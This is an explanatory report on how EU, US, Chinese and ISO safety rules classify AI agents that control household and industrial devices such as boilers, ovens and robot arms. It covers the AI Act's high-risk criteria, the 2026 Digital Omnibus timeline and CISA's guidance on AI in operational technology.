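| Mitigation | Triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions | A camera system that stops the arm when it detects a hand |

Monitoring counts as a safety function even if the AI controls nothing, because a missed fault could later hurt somebody. The Commission also gives examples of AI that has no safety function but is dangerous if it fails, such as software that times the closing of lift doors for efficiency.

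The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Setting a boiler's temperature and shutting it down

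The European Commission discusses an example much like an agent that chooses room temperatures to suit a family's habits. It concludes that such a system isn't a safety component if its failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills.

Whether a device is a safety component may depend on who lives in the home. According to a footnote, some thermostats and smart door locks could be safety components, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially around children and vulnerable people. The same concern applies to an agent that can turn off the heating in a frail person's home during a freeze.

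It may also change if the agent replaces the thermostat and switches the burner directly. The Commission's closest example is AI that makes combustion more efficient in a household gas appliance. That AI is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A provider could reasonably argue that the boiler's independent cut-out prevents the agent's mistakes from endangering anyone, but would need to show that the cut-out is dependable enough for the number of demands the agent creates. The Commission defines endangerment as "an increase in hazard", and in the earlier calculation the agent made bursts more frequent even with a cut-out.

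In the second case, the provider sells an agent to decide when the boiler must shut down to prevent overheating. The agent's intended purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component no matter how rarely it fails.

The boiler should also meet the second condition, because the EU's regulation on gas appliances requires an outside body to examine each type of boiler before sale. The shutdown agent would then be high-risk, while the agent that only chooses comfortable temperatures would not.

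An oven with Wi-Fi doesn't meet the second condition, although an agent's mistake could set fire to the towel inside and the agent might well count as a safety component. The oven comes under the EU's directive on radio equipment, which the Commission notes lets manufacturers assess safety themselves. Needing an outside assessment for radio interference wouldn't change the result, because the July amendment excludes products that need one only for risks unrelated to health and safety. The US military matrix, by contrast, was stricter about the oven than about the boiler.

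A general-purpose agent may not meet even the first condition. The Commission accepts that an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk, so the agent doesn't have to run inside the boiler. But a safety component must be part of the product or intended to be part of it, and the provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. An agent sold to control boilers is clearly closer to the definition than a general assistant that the owner connects to a boiler through Home Assistant. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, but it may be hard to show that a general assistant has such a purpose.

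### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It gave companies more time and changed which law sets the AI rules for machines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of safety functions with self-evolving behaviour |
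| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as gas boilers |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The original date for regulated products was 2 August 2027, so the boiler's shutdown agent has an extra year. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this change as a late proposal that was long contentious.

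The Machinery Regulation will therefore cover the robot arm for about a year and a half before the new AI requirements have to apply. During that time, a camera system that stops the arm may need an outside assessment, but the assessor may not have AI requirements as detailed as the AI Act's.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a supplier replaces the language model behind a boiler agent in 2029, someone will have to decide whether that is a significant change. For a shutdown agent it should be, because test results for the old model don't apply to the new one.

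### Language models in industrial plants

The clearest official advice on language models and safety is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with two other American agencies and partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment, such as a power station's turbines or a waterworks' valves.

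The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads the people running the plant.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. This advice is broader than the stricter rules in the Machinery Regulation because it covers ordinary commands as well as safety functions. The agencies worry that AI may respond too slowly and that a problem may grow before operators notice it.

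Much of their technical advice is about limiting the AI's access to the equipment. They prefer a design in which the plant sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back in. In one of their examples, a system that predicts when equipment needs maintenance can read the plant's data but can't change anything. If AI does take part in control, operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch.

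The guidance is voluntary and meant for organisations that run critical infrastructure, which usually have engineers on duty to review commands. If a homeowner copied the read-only connection, the agent could report that the house was cold but couldn't turn on the heating.

### Robots and consumer products

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. Safety functions such as a protective stop have to work whether a fixed program or an agent moves the arm. The standard doesn't cover household robots. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers several kinds of personal care robot, and ISO 25785-1 is being developed for robots that have to balance actively to stay upright, as most humanoids do.

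ISO standards are voluntary, but they can become legal benchmarks. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group heard that the Commission was still preparing its first decision on which standards would have this status under the new regulation. Meeting ISO 10218 doesn't by itself show that an agent is safe, because an agent can use a robot with a fully compliant stop function to pour the wrong chemical.

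American consumer product law mostly takes effect after sale, and household appliances have no general approval process. A company must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, whether or not the product uses AI. It isn't obvious that an oven is defective if it correctly follows a command from an agent its owner authorised.

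China requires listed types of products, including many household appliances, to be certified before sale. The requirement depends on the product type, so connecting an agent to an appliance doesn't by itself extend the certification to the agent.

### Comparing the triggers

The table compares the main rules, using an agent that gives ordinary commands and has no safety function.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it cover the agent? | Legal force |
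|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, outside assessment of AI | Function and technology | No | Binding from January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, general duties | Type of product | Indirectly, through the machine's manufacturer | Binding from January 2027 |
| AI Act, for products | Function or effects of failure, and whether the product needs outside assessment | Sometimes | Binding from August 2028 |
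| CISA guidance | Technology and setting | Yes, in critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
| ISO 10218 | Type of robot | Indirectly, through the robot's protections | Voluntary, but can support legal compliance |
| US consumer product law | A defect that could cause serious harm | Only if the product counts as defective | Binding |

Severity alone triggers none of these rules, but it influences some of them. When the Commission decides which machines belong on the Machinery Regulation's lists, it has to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid it, which are nearly the same factors as in a risk graph. It also has to consider how many people could be affected, which a risk graph for a single machine can easily miss. But the Commission assesses whole categories of machines, so it doesn't distinguish an arm that carries acid from one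 that carries empty racks.

Several of the rules don't fully cover AI that has no safety function but can still create the hazard. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 does address such AI when it can indirectly affect a safety function. The Machinery Regulation's AI categories exclude it. The AI Act covers it if its failure would endanger somebody, but excludes the oven because of how EU law assesses ovens. The Act may also exclude a general-purpose agent because nobody sold it as part of a boiler.

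Manufacturers can argue that existing product law already fills this gap. A machine has to be safe when another device connects to it, and its manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse. If the manufacturer meets those duties, it shouldn't matter whether a person, a timer or an agent sends the command, so a second set of rules for the agent would add paperwork without making anyone safer. EU lawmakers partly accepted this concern when they moved the AI rules for machinery into the Machinery Regulation to avoid overlap.

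The argument is strong for hazards the device can detect, such as overheating water in a boiler with a good cut-out. A manufacturer that gives a robot arm a network connection can also hardly claim that control by an agent was unforeseeable. The argument is much weaker for the towel in the oven. The manufacturer may have met every requirement for the oven, the agent's supplier may never have mentioned ovens, and the owner who connected the two probably didn't assess the combination. None of these laws specifically requires even a simple remedy, such as a remote setting that turns itself off after each run.
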